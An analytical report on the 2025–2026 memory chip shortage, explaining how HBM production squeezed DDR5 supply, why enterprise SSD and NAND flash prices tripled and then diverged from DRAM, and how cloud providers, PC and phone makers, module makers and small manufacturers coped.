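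HBM was a major cause of the shortage but not the only one. Making it reduced the amount of DDR5 that factories could produce, and server demand then exceeded the remaining supply. The usual explanation is that HBM pushed up the price of DDR5, but by 2026 scarce DDR5 was also pushing up the price of HBM.

### Where the next wafer goes

Memory makers could move few wafers to DDR5 in August 2026, even though it would have brought in the most revenue per wafer. They had already signed HBM contracts for the year, and failing to deliver would have upset customers such as NVIDIA, whose orders they wanted in later years. Diverting wafers from HBM would also have left expensive stacking equipment idle.

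How manufacturers divide wafers between HBM and DDR5 in 2027 depends on how far HBM prices rise. On the calculation above, HBM prices would have to rise by about 110% for an HBM wafer to bring in as much as a DDR5 wafer did in the third quarter. TrendForce expected an increase of 70–140%, so either product could bring in more per wafer. 박 reported in October that Micron expects steep HBM price increases to narrow the profit gap, which will probably give manufacturers less reason to move wafers back to DDR5.

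Micron's policy also keeps it from putting every wafer into whichever product earns most in a given quarter. In June it told analysts that it aimed to keep its share of the HBM market in line with its share of DRAM as a whole, and that it wanted to serve customers in every part of the market. Its mobile, PC, automotive and embedded units brought in almost 40% of revenue.

Any wafers moved back to DDR5 will add a large number of gigabytes. In the 100-wafer factory example, moving five wafers from HBM to DDR5 would reduce HBM output by 1.7 units and raise DDR5 output by five units, or about 6%. PC makers would not necessarily get the extra chips, because cloud providers also wanted more RDIMMs. Micron's PC and mobile business shipped less that summer despite its very high margins.

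## Why enterprise SSD prices rose at the same time

Enterprise SSDs store data on NAND flash, not DRAM, but their prices more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, close to the rise for conventional DRAM. Cloud providers were buying both SSDs and DRAM for AI servers, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron made both. But a shortage of hard drives had also pushed buyers towards flash. By November 2026, forecasters expected flash prices to fall while DRAM stayed scarce.

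### Prices from late 2025 to the end of 2026

TechSpot's figure of 15–35% for enterprise SSDs was reasonable for November 2025. TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 4Q25* (2025) reports that suppliers were raising contract prices by more than 20% that quarter. The steepest increase came in the next quarter, when major suppliers' stocks fell to historic lows and contract prices rose by about 80%, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Agent Boom Triggers Enterprise SSD Supply Crunch* (2026).

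The table's later enterprise figures come from TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 2Q26* (2026) and *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). The figures for all NAND flash are also TrendForce's, taken from I-Connect007's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25, Driven by Spillover Demand*, Tom's Hardware's *dram and nand contract prices to climb again in q2*, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026).

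| Quarter | Enterprise SSD contracts | All NAND flash contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | Over 20% | 5–10% (forecast) |
| Q1 2026 | About 80% | About 60% |
| Q2 2026 | 48–53% | 70–75% (forecast) |
| Q3 2026 | 20–25% | 10–15% (forecast) |
| Q4 2026 | – | 8–13% (forecast) |

On these figures, a drive that cost $1,000 at the end of 2025 cost $1,800 in the first quarter of 2026, about $2,700 in the second and $3,200–3,400 in the third. Overall flash prices rose faster than enterprise SSD prices in the second quarter because the increases had spread to every kind of flash product, including those for PCs and phones. By late July, consumer SSDs cost 220% more than a year earlier, according to Warwick's *State of play* (2026).

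In August 2026 enterprise SSDs were still scarce, but the shortage was easing. TrendForce found at the end of July that suppliers had raised production and were filling more of each order, and that buyers had begun to resist further price increases. The third-quarter price rise of 20–25% happens to fall within TechSpot's range, but it applied to drives that already cost far more than in November 2025.

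The spot price of 512 Gb of flash, by contrast, slumped in June and then climbed to $21, according to a Wccftech report that NewMaxx (2026) linked to on 15 August in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Production Ramp-Up Is Now Squeezing TLC NAND Supply*.

### What AI systems store on SSDs

Training an AI model requires reading a very large dataset from storage, often many times, and fast enough to keep the AI processors busy. The system also saves copies of the partly trained model at intervals so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work.

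During inference, SSDs hold the databases that AI agents search and the intermediate data that no longer fits in HBM. If the system discards that intermediate data, the AI processors have to calculate it again when the user returns. Keeping it on an SSD can be cheaper than recalculating it, although an SSD is much slower than DRAM.

The DRAM shortage increased this demand. DRAMeXchange reported in June that DRAM's limited capacity and rising cost were forcing system designers to use fast SSDs as an extra layer of memory below it. A cloud provider that couldn't get enough RDIMMs could move some less urgent data to flash, which made flash scarcer too.

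#### What Vera Rubin added

NVIDIA designed its Vera Rubin systems with this use of storage in mind. They include BlueField-4, a processor that manages network and storage traffic. The launch of BlueField-4 helped make high-capacity SSDs critical components for AI, according to TrendForce's *(Revised) Enterprise SSD Contract Price 1Q26* (2026). By July, flash makers were assigning more capacity to enterprise SSDs, partly because of the gradual rollout of Vera Rubin.

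The new Vera Rubin systems had probably added little to actual use of flash by August, although the Wccftech headline attributed that month's price rise to them. In late July, TrendForce said shipments of new server platforms were delayed and expected the delay to cool prices. On 1 September, DRAMeXchange's *Higher Prices and Shipments Drive Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors' Revenue* (2026) attributed third-quarter demand partly to large shipments of NVIDIA's older GB-series racks and did not mention Vera Rubin. Advance orders could still have raised prices before many of the new racks arrived.

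In July, DRAMeXchange reported that buyers were stockpiling SSDs while a shortage of ordinary processors held back server shipments. Earlier in the year, TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 1Q26* (2026) had attributed the price rise partly to double booking, where a customer places the same order with more than one supplier. Sales therefore exceeded what data centres were installing, and buyers could later use their stock and order less.

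### The shortage of hard drives

Cloud providers keep much of their data on large hard drives, which are slow but cheap. In 2025 they couldn't get enough of these drives because manufacturers had not expanded their production lines and waited a long time for components. North American cloud providers therefore turned to enterprise SSDs for data they would normally have kept on hard drives.

Most of this demand went to drives with QLC flash, which stores four bits in each memory cell, compared with three for TLC flash. The extra bit makes QLC cheaper per gigabyte but slower, and speed matters less for data that a company seldom rewrites.

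The switch surprised the flash industry, which had expected prices to stabilise in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007. Urgent orders from cloud providers changed that outlook. SanDisk, which makes flash but no DRAM, raised its prices by 10%, and Micron stopped giving quotes for flash because of uncertainty over prices and capacity. Micron's pause came before Samsung suspended its DDR5 contract prices that autumn.

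Few people foresaw how far prices would rise. In September 2025, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast price increases through the third quarter of 2026 but only "mild tightness" in supply. Enterprise SSD prices more than tripled over roughly that period.

By July 2026 QLC enterprise SSDs cost about 15 times as much per gigabyte as hard drives. If a hard drive cost $20 per terabyte, for example, the SSD would cost $300. SSDs use less space and can save electricity, but those savings would have to be worth $280 per terabyte over the drive's life. For data that people seldom read, many companies would do better to wait for a hard drive. The hard drive shortage had led cloud providers to buy flash, which helped make flash too expensive for some of the same uses.

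### Why manufacturers made too little flash

In early 2025, flash makers were still limiting output to rebalance the market after a period of oversupply, according to TrendForce's *AI Demand Fuels Enterprise SSD Growth* (2025). When orders surged that autumn, most upgraded existing lines instead of building new factories. The exception was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese flash maker.

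The companies that also make DRAM had a further reason to hold back on flash, because DRAM was more profitable. They put DRAM first and relied on finer processes to increase flash output, but these did not increase it enough. In mid-August 2026, suppliers were still prioritizing investment in DRAM and HBM, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026).

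But favouring DRAM cannot explain all of the restraint. Kioxia of Japan and SanDisk of the United States took about a quarter of NAND revenue in the second quarter, and neither company makes DRAM, yet SanDisk also increased its shipments cautiously. Companies like these are more likely to have held back because they remembered past losses.

Flash makers invested little compared with their sales. TrendForce expects the industry to invest $29.9 billion in flash in 2027, 26.7% more than in 2026, which implies about $24 billion for 2026. The five largest listed suppliers had revenue of $68.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

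#### Enterprise drives before consumer drives

Manufacturers also gave more of their flash to data centres. Micron, for example, moved capacity from phones and retail products to enterprise SSDs.

In the second quarter, the five largest suppliers' revenue from enterprise SSDs rose 103.6% to $37.6 billion, while their total flash revenue rose 77%. Enterprise SSDs grew from about 47% of that total in the first quarter to 55% in the second.

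Higher prices account for only part of the growth in enterprise SSD revenue. If enterprise contract prices rose by 48–53%, shipments must have risen by about a third. If average flash prices rose by 70–75%, as TrendForce had forecast, total flash shipments rose by only 1–4%, so other buyers must have received less flash than in the previous quarter. The estimate is rough because contract prices don't cover every sale, but the gap between the two growth rates is too wide for rounding to explain.

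### The DRAM inside an SSD

Many enterprise SSDs contain DDR4 DRAM chips. A drive cannot overwrite flash in place, so its controller writes each change to a new location and keeps a table of where everything is. The controller holds this table in DRAM because it reads the table for almost every request. In a common design, the table needs four bytes for every four kilobytes of data, or about 1 GB of DRAM for each terabyte of flash.

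An 8 TB drive of this kind needs about 8 GB of DRAM, or eight of the 8 Gb DDR4 chips whose contract price DRAMeXchange tracks. Those chips cost $92 at the January price of $11.50 each and $192 at the July price of $24. Very large QLC drives often use a coarser mapping table to save memory.

DigiTimes reported on 8 July that the shortage of enterprise SSDs was raising third-quarter contract prices for 8 Gb DDR4 chips (Han, 2026, *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*). The July price in DRAMeXchange's series was 50% higher than April's.

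DDR4 prices probably rose mainly because Taiwanese companies could not expand output fast enough to make up for the large manufacturers' cuts. Demand for server SSDs also helped keep the price rising, because it held up while demand for DDR4 in televisions and set-top boxes was weak.

The DRAM shortage also limited the supply of drives, because a manufacturer with plenty of flash could still lack the DRAM to finish them. In July DRAMeXchange reported that suppliers did not have enough of their own DRAM for small, fast enterprise SSDs, and that prices were still rising as a result.

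Purchasing also linked DRAM and enterprise SSDs. Many server customers preferred Samsung because it could supply both, and a cloud provider short of RDIMMs had reason to stay on good terms with such a supplier.

### The split in autumn 2026

Before August, TrendForce expected the DRAM and NAND flash markets to diverge. On 25 July, TechNews' *新增產能將開出，NAND Flash 市場迎供需考驗* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that flash supply would stay tight in 2026 and ease in 2027 as new capacity opened. Three days later, TrendForce published a study of the coming year whose title paired "DRAM Structural Tightness" with "NAND Flash Oversupply".

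*NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reported that by early November, after about 18 months of increases, suppliers were saying flash prices could rise no further. Around 19 November, as distributors were trying to clear their stock, TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) reported a sharp drop in spot prices. On 23 November the average spot price of 512 Gb of flash was $13.79, 권 reported, about a third below the $21 that Wccftech had given in August.

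Chinese cloud companies were the main reason for the change. They cut their enterprise SSD orders for 2027 by more than US cloud providers added to theirs. They already held large stocks of drives, were competing fiercely on the price of AI services, and could not get enough AI processors, without which an AI data centre has little use for SSDs.

Supply was growing at the same time. YMTC had 14% of worldwide flash shipments in the second quarter, behind Samsung (25%) and SK hynix (22%), according to Counterpoint figures that 권 cites. It was expanding production and had become more flexible in price negotiations. YMTC can also supply flash for drives that Chinese cloud companies design themselves. Such drives already met nearly 20% of those companies' needs in 2025, and YMTC's flash was a key factor, according to TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q25*.

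TrendForce now expects flash contract prices to fall by 0–5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices in every product category to fall from the second quarter. It expects the average price at the end of that year to be 20–25% below its level in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%* (2026). Even then, flash would cost about 2.4–2.9 times as much as at the end of 2025, based on the contract figures above.

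TrendForce does not expect conventional DRAM prices to fall broadly until the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

### How far the two shortages had one cause

Spending on AI servers was the largest shared cause of the rise in DRAM and flash prices. It also led manufacturers to favour DRAM over flash, and customers to use flash to make up for missing DRAM. But if demand for DRAM had been the whole explanation, flash should have stayed scarce for as long as DRAM did.

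The Chinese order cuts are the best test because they affected both products at about the same time. Other cloud providers bought the server DRAM instead but did not want enough extra SSDs to make up for the cuts, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

The main reason for the difference is probably that buyers can do without new flash more easily than new DRAM. A server cannot run without DRAM, but its owner can move old data to hard drives, delete some of it or use drives already in the warehouse. HBM also takes a growing share of DRAM wafers, while no flash product uses up factory capacity in the same way. Faster growth in flash production explains only a small part of the difference. TrendForce expects flash supply to grow by 25–30% in 2027, and SK hynix expects the DRAM demand that the industry can meet to grow by about 25%.

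This interpretation relies partly on forecasts, and TrendForce badly underestimated the flash shortage in September 2025. The firm says the depth of the downturn will depend on how quickly Chinese cloud companies use up their stocks and whether China changes its restrictions on buying foreign AI processors. In July, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026) also warned that rapid adoption of AI agents could bring the flash market back into balance or prolong the sellers' advantage.

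## Which buyers went short and what they did

Cloud providers came closest to getting the memory they ordered. Small companies without long-term agreements received the least, and some lost deliveries that suppliers had already promised. Makers of phones, PCs and game consoles raised prices or put less memory in their devices. No buyer is known to have blamed its difficulties on a halt in new orders in August 2026.

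### How much buyers received

Manufacturers don't publish a ranking of their customers, so the order in the table is inferred from how each group buys and from the only known figures broken down by type of buyer. Those figures date from autumn 2025 and come from Tom's Hardware's *Server DRAM prices surge up to 50%*, which drew on DigiTimes.

| Buyer | Usual way of buying in 2026 | Share of orders met, autumn 2025 |
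|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Multi-year agreements, plus extra orders | About 70% |
| Server makers | Contracts with manufacturers | No separate figure |
| Large PC and phone brands | Mostly quarterly contracts | No separate figure |
| Module makers | Quarterly or monthly allocations | No separate figure |
| Distributors and small manufacturers | Whatever larger customers leave | 35–40% |
| People who build their own PCs | Shops | Not applicable |

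Supply seems to have tightened after that. In spring 2026 Samsung told investors that it was meeting a record low share of demand, according to PC Gamer's *Our demand fulfillment rate is now at a record low*. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis* still found low fulfilment rates for server memory in the third quarter. Neither source gives a percentage.

Wccftech's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027*, citing Nikkei, gives an estimate of the shortfall, but it is hard to interpret. Manufacturers that met 60% of demand would need to raise output by two thirds to meet all of it, yet the article gives the required increase as 12% a year.

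Buyers inflate their orders in a shortage, so the 70% figure may overstate how short cloud providers were. The gap between their 70% and the small buyers' 35–40% is more informative, unless small buyers inflated their orders much more than cloud providers did.

### Cloud providers and server makers

Many cloud providers had budgeted for a 30% rise in server DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2025. They agreed to pay up to 50% more and still received only part of what they ordered. By June 2026 they were securing supply through 2028, according to Han (2026), in *Nvidia's AI ramp deepens memory squeeze as cloud providers lock up supply*.

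In the third quarter, TrendForce found that buyers of server memory were also building up spare stock so that a missing module would not delay assembly. This left fewer modules for other buyers.

In August, contract server manufacturers told Microsoft, Google, Oracle and other large customers that servers with NVIDIA's AI chips would cost more. Many of the increases exceed 15%, and they apply to systems shipped from early 2027, according to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Fortune and based on unnamed people familiar with the notices. The increase depends on the chip generation and the amount of memory.

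DDR5 alone probably can't explain an increase of that size. In the earlier example of cloud providers' costs, a server sells for $400,000 and contains $34,000 of DDR5. A 15% increase on that server is $60,000, and the DDR5 would have to nearly triple in price to add that much. Higher HBM prices are a more likely cause, since TrendForce expected them to rise by 70–140% in 2027, and the SSDs would also add to the cost.

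Fortune is partly right that the increase is a sign of the memory makers' power over even the strongest company in the industry. But NVIDIA keeps 75% of its revenue after production costs, so it could have absorbed some of the increase if it had feared losing customers. Cloud providers are developing their own AI chips, though these need scarce memory too.

There is less evidence about companies that sell ordinary servers to businesses. In *Memory & NAND Flash Crisis* (2026), NAND Research judged in May that the shortage favoured vendors with scale and established suppliers. Server buyers faced high prices for upgrades. Burke and colleagues bought 128 GB of registered DDR5 for $1,060 in 2024, and in September 2026 they found a similar set from a third-party seller for $6,800. A server maker with a contract would have paid much less.

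### PC and phone brands

PC brands faced slightly steeper price rises than server buyers in the first quarter of 2026, when contract prices rose about 100% for PC DRAM and 90% for server DRAM, according to NAND Research.

Asus, HP and Dell had the money but struggled to get allocations, according to a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Zuhair relays in *PC Makers Are Fighting for Memory Capacity*. PC makers approached Samsung and SK hynix directly for long-term agreements, with little success. The article is undated, but its forecast that DDR5 prices would rise by up to 45% "next year" suggests it was written in late 2025. By about May 2026, Apple and Dell were bringing purchases forward to avoid further price increases, according to SemiMedia.

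Many companies passed the higher cost of memory on to customers. Apple raised prices across its laptops and tablets, and Tim Cook, then its chief executive, compared the rise in memory prices to a "100-year flood". From 1 August, Microsoft charged $100 more for Xbox consoles with 512 GB of storage and $150 more for those with 1 TB, and it was withdrawing the 2 TB model. Xbox said its memory and storage costs had risen more than 2.5 times and that it expected them to double again by autumn 2027. Burke and colleagues, who collected these announcements, also list price increases by Amazon, Nintendo and Sony.

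#### Phone shipments

Burke and colleagues report that the research firm IDC forecasts a 16.7% fall in worldwide smartphone shipments in 2026 and a 27.6% rise in the average price, to $581. These figures imply that the average price in 2025 was about $455 and that total spending on phones will rise by about 6% in 2026 (0.833 × 1.276 = 1.063).

The price of any particular phone may have risen by less than 27.6%, because the average also rises when manufacturers stop making cheap models, which have little profit to absorb higher memory prices. Phones use low-power DRAM, so the forecast is stronger evidence of a general DRAM shortage than of a DDR5 shortage.

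#### PC shipments

In December 2025 TrendForce forecast that notebook shipments would fall 5.4% in 2026. The forecast was probably too optimistic, because DRAM contract prices more than tripled over the following three quarters. Borecraft's blog post *Memory crunch is breaking notebook seasonality*, which cites the TrendForce release, describes notebook contract manufacturers turning to AI servers.

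The forecast for Japan is much worse. MM Research Institute, a Japanese firm, expected PC shipments there to fall by nearly 40% in the current fiscal year, according to TechNews' *記憶體飆漲 日本今年度 PC 出貨量恐暴減近 4 成* (2026). The firm attributed the drop to rising PC prices and the end of a wave of replacements that had lifted shipments by about 30% to a record the year before.

For every 100 PCs Japan shipped two years ago, it shipped about 130 last year and would ship about 80 this year. The end of the boom could account for 30 of the 50-PC drop. The remaining 20 is a better estimate of the effect of memory prices, although some customers who replaced their PCs early would not have bought one this year at any price.

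### Module makers

Module makers raised money and bought chips before prices could rise again. According to Notebookcheck, Adata held NT$30 billion ($948 million) of inventory in March 2026 and wanted more than NT$35 billion by the end of that month. *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (Uko, 2026) reports that by late July Apacer, a smaller Taiwanese rival, had stockpiled $383 million of memory and raised another $124 million to secure supply.

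Most Taiwanese module and storage companies had broken revenue records despite the chip shortage, and sales had tripled within months, Notebookcheck reported. However, large stocks become a risk if prices fall, and the spot market was already weakening in November.

The German brand Exceleram had run out of stock by early 2026. Its sales dropped sharply, and it cancelled its stand at the Computex trade show because it had no reason to look for new resellers. Some of its partners stopped assembling PCs. Steffen Eisenstein, its vice president of product, said demand recovered slightly from the second quarter but margins were far smaller than they appeared (Wilson, 2026, *Exceleram warns RAM shortage is still escalating*).

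Apacer's chief executive warned that chip supply to module makers could fall by more than 70% in 2027. His company sells memory and was raising money to buy more of it, so he had an interest in making the shortage sound severe. But in October, industry sources also expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*).

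The October figure makes more sense as a forecast for lower-priority customers than for total output, because Samsung and SK hynix both expected to ship more DRAM in the fourth quarter. Suppose a manufacturer's output rises from 100 units to 115, and its priority customers take 97 units instead of 70. Everyone else gets 18 units instead of 30, a cut of 40%.

### Distributors, small manufacturers and home builders

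Wang, citing Nikkei, reported that by early November 2026 a Japanese electronics distributor had stopped accepting new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones. This is the clearest known case in 2026 of a supplier turning buyers away. A small manufacturer that had lost its usual source of memory could not have bought from this distributor, even at a higher price.

Small manufacturers often make products that people don't think of as computers, such as medical scanners. Burke and colleagues quote a TechInsights executive who told the New York Times that the shortage could raise the price of these scanners or stop some from being built. A manufacturer of such equipment needs few chips, so memory makers have little reason to favour it. If it changes the memory, it may also have to test the whole machine again.

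People who build their own PCs could still find DDR5 in shops, so their main problem was the price. Burke and colleagues report that 64 GB kits averaged $1,300–1,400 by September, up from $240 a year earlier. Some products disappeared, including the registered memory they had bought in 2024.

### Buyers affected by a halt

TechSpot's report of halted orders almost certainly dates from November 2025, and the best-documented case of a buyer losing supply is from that autumn. Transcend, a Taiwanese module maker, had worked with Samsung for 32 years. In a magazine interview that TrendForce cites, Transcend's chairman, Peter Shu, said Samsung delivered no DRAM in October and then gave no price for November.

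Transcend blamed demand from data centres, which the chip makers were supplying first. Samsung might have sent Transcend very little that October even without the pause in pricing, so it is unclear how much of the loss the pause caused.

Other buyers still had supply problems after contract deals resumed. On 8 December 2025, the embedded-computer maker TechNexion told customers that Micron, Kingston, Samsung, SK hynix and others had suddenly postponed deliveries and withdrawn commitments. TechNexion's *DDR and eMMC Allocation Notice* (2025) attributes this to suppliers prioritising large data-centre customers.

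The closest evidence for August 2026 comes from Exceleram. Eisenstein said in September that in some cases the company had received no offers for the chips it needed "for weeks", which could well include part of August. He did not name the manufacturers or mention a halt in orders, and he dated the start of the crisis to the fourth quarter of 2025. His account is equally consistent with a manufacturer that stopped quoting prices to small customers and with ordinary rationing.

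According to Han, PC brands and module makers were already warning in June that they had little room to place additional orders, so a buyer who failed to get extra memory in August would have faced a problem at least two months old. The other effects can also be explained without a halt in new orders. Xbox prices rose on August 1, IDC's phone forecast covers the whole year, and the notices about NVIDIA servers concern the cost of systems shipped in 2027.

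### Fitting less memory or older memory

To stretch scarce DRAM, PC makers considered making 8 GB the standard for mid-range laptops, according to Zuhair. A brand with enough DRAM for a million 16 GB laptops could build 1.33 million if half of them had 8 GB. But software makers recommend at least 16 GB for such laptops, and many thin models have soldered memory, so owners can't add more later. Another option was to delay new models, which some companies had already done.

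DDR4 was a cheaper alternative for companies and home PC builders whose processors could use it. By June 2026 the industry was restarting production of DDR4 modules and compatible motherboards, according to *Production of DDR4 memory and motherboards is restarting amid unprecedented memory shortages* (Roach and Alcorn, 2026). Intel and AMD also kept supplying older processors that work with DDR4.

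Buyers switched to DDR4 because it was cheaper. On 24 August, a 16 GB DDR5 module cost about 350,000 won on average in South Korean shops, and a DDR4 module of the same size about 200,000, according to *DDR5 이어 DDR4도 오른다...PC 시장 메모리 값 급등* (권, 2026). In the previous week, processors for the two sockets that can use DDR4 made up 36% of desktop processor sales on the price comparison site Danawa. Those for AMD's newest socket, which takes only DDR5, made up 47%. The share of buyers who chose DDR4 was probably below 36%, because one of the two sockets also works with DDR5.

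The saving was likely to shrink. The investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that DDR4 prices would rise by up to 50% in the third quarter and by at least another 10% in the fourth. If the price of the Korean DDR4 module rose by 50% and the DDR5 module's price stayed the same, the saving would fall from 150,000 won to 50,000 won.

Micron began making DDR4 at a factory in Virginia in May, but TrendForce judged that this mostly relocated equipment from Taiwan and would add little to world supply. TrendForce expected DDR4 to fall to about 7% of Micron's DRAM output in 2026. Nanya's customers and major shareholders were already securing its limited third-quarter capacity in June, according to *DDR4 shortage tightens as Nanya capacity fills and prices climb* (Han, 2026). PC owners who switched to DDR4 still had to compete for it with cloud and server operators, who were also short of it.

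Large PC makers had less reason to switch. A purchasing manager at one foreign PC maker told Kwon that prices of processors for both kinds of memory were rising at a similar rate, and that the company would move to DDR5 models starting in 2027. It had already bought enough DDR4 for its remaining needs.

Even the price of DDR2, a standard from 2003, rose by up to 60% as buyers accepted older specifications to secure supply (James, 2026, *2003-era DDR2 memory prices jump up to 60%*). TrendForce expected a further 40% rise in the third quarter. Few current computers can use DDR2, so it was an option mainly for makers of simple electronic equipment.

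### Chinese chips

PC brands also turned to CXMT, the Chinese DRAM manufacturer. By mid-July they had reportedly booked its shipments through the end of 2027, according to *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026). Supply-chain sources said the United States had briefly planned to add CXMT to its entity list, which restricts exports to listed companies, but had not announced this. Brands were encouraged by easing US-China tension and by reports that Apple had tested CXMT's memory and lobbied the US government.

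CXMT's shipments were booked so far ahead that it could offer little to a small manufacturer that started looking for memory in August. It also made far too little to replace what the three large makers were sending to data centres.

Buying from CXMT still carried political risk. An entity listing could cut the company off from American equipment and slow its growth. It would not in itself forbid PC makers to buy CXMT's chips, but it could make brands nervous about using them in products for the US market.

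SemiMedia reported that Kyung Kye-hyun, a former head of Samsung's chip business, said Chinese memory makers' planned investments could noticeably increase supply and ease prices in the second half of 2027 if they lead to actual output.

### Samsung's outsourced modules

In September the South Korean outlet The Elec reported that Samsung was moving more assembly of DDR5 modules and SSDs to outside companies, according to Ubergizmo's *Samsung Offloads DDR5 Module Output To Shield PC Market From AI Shortages* (2026). Dreamtech was converting a plant in India to make more than 50 million memory modules a year. Hanyang Digitech was expanding in Vietnam, and SFA Semicon in the Philippines was receiving DDR5 assembly and testing machines from Samsung's plant at Onyang.

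The shortage was of DDR5 chips, so Dreamtech's modules would help supply keep up with demand only if Samsung had more chips than it could put on modules. Ubergizmo suggests that the modules should help, even if they do not lower prices, but they still need chips made from memory wafers. If each of Dreamtech's 50 million modules were a 16 GB PC module with eight chips, they would need 400 million chips a year.

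The move could even leave PC buyers with less memory. Samsung was converting the packaging lines it freed in South Korea to HBM, and the added capacity would let it use more of its DRAM wafers for HBM.

### Renting computing from the cloud

Burke and colleagues report that smaller businesses that could no longer afford to upgrade their own servers rented computing from cloud providers instead. They also report that Amazon has publicly said the rising cost of on-site hardware will lead more customers to consider its cloud services.

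Renting servers can reduce upfront spending and the amount of memory needed. A cloud provider can divide one server among several customers, so a company that needs a large machine for two hours a day does not have to buy memory that sits idle for the other 22. Renting saves no memory if the server is in constant use, and the rent eventually has to cover the provider's own memory costs. The company may also have to move its data and rewrite some of its software, which makes it harder to go back to its own servers if memory becomes cheap again.
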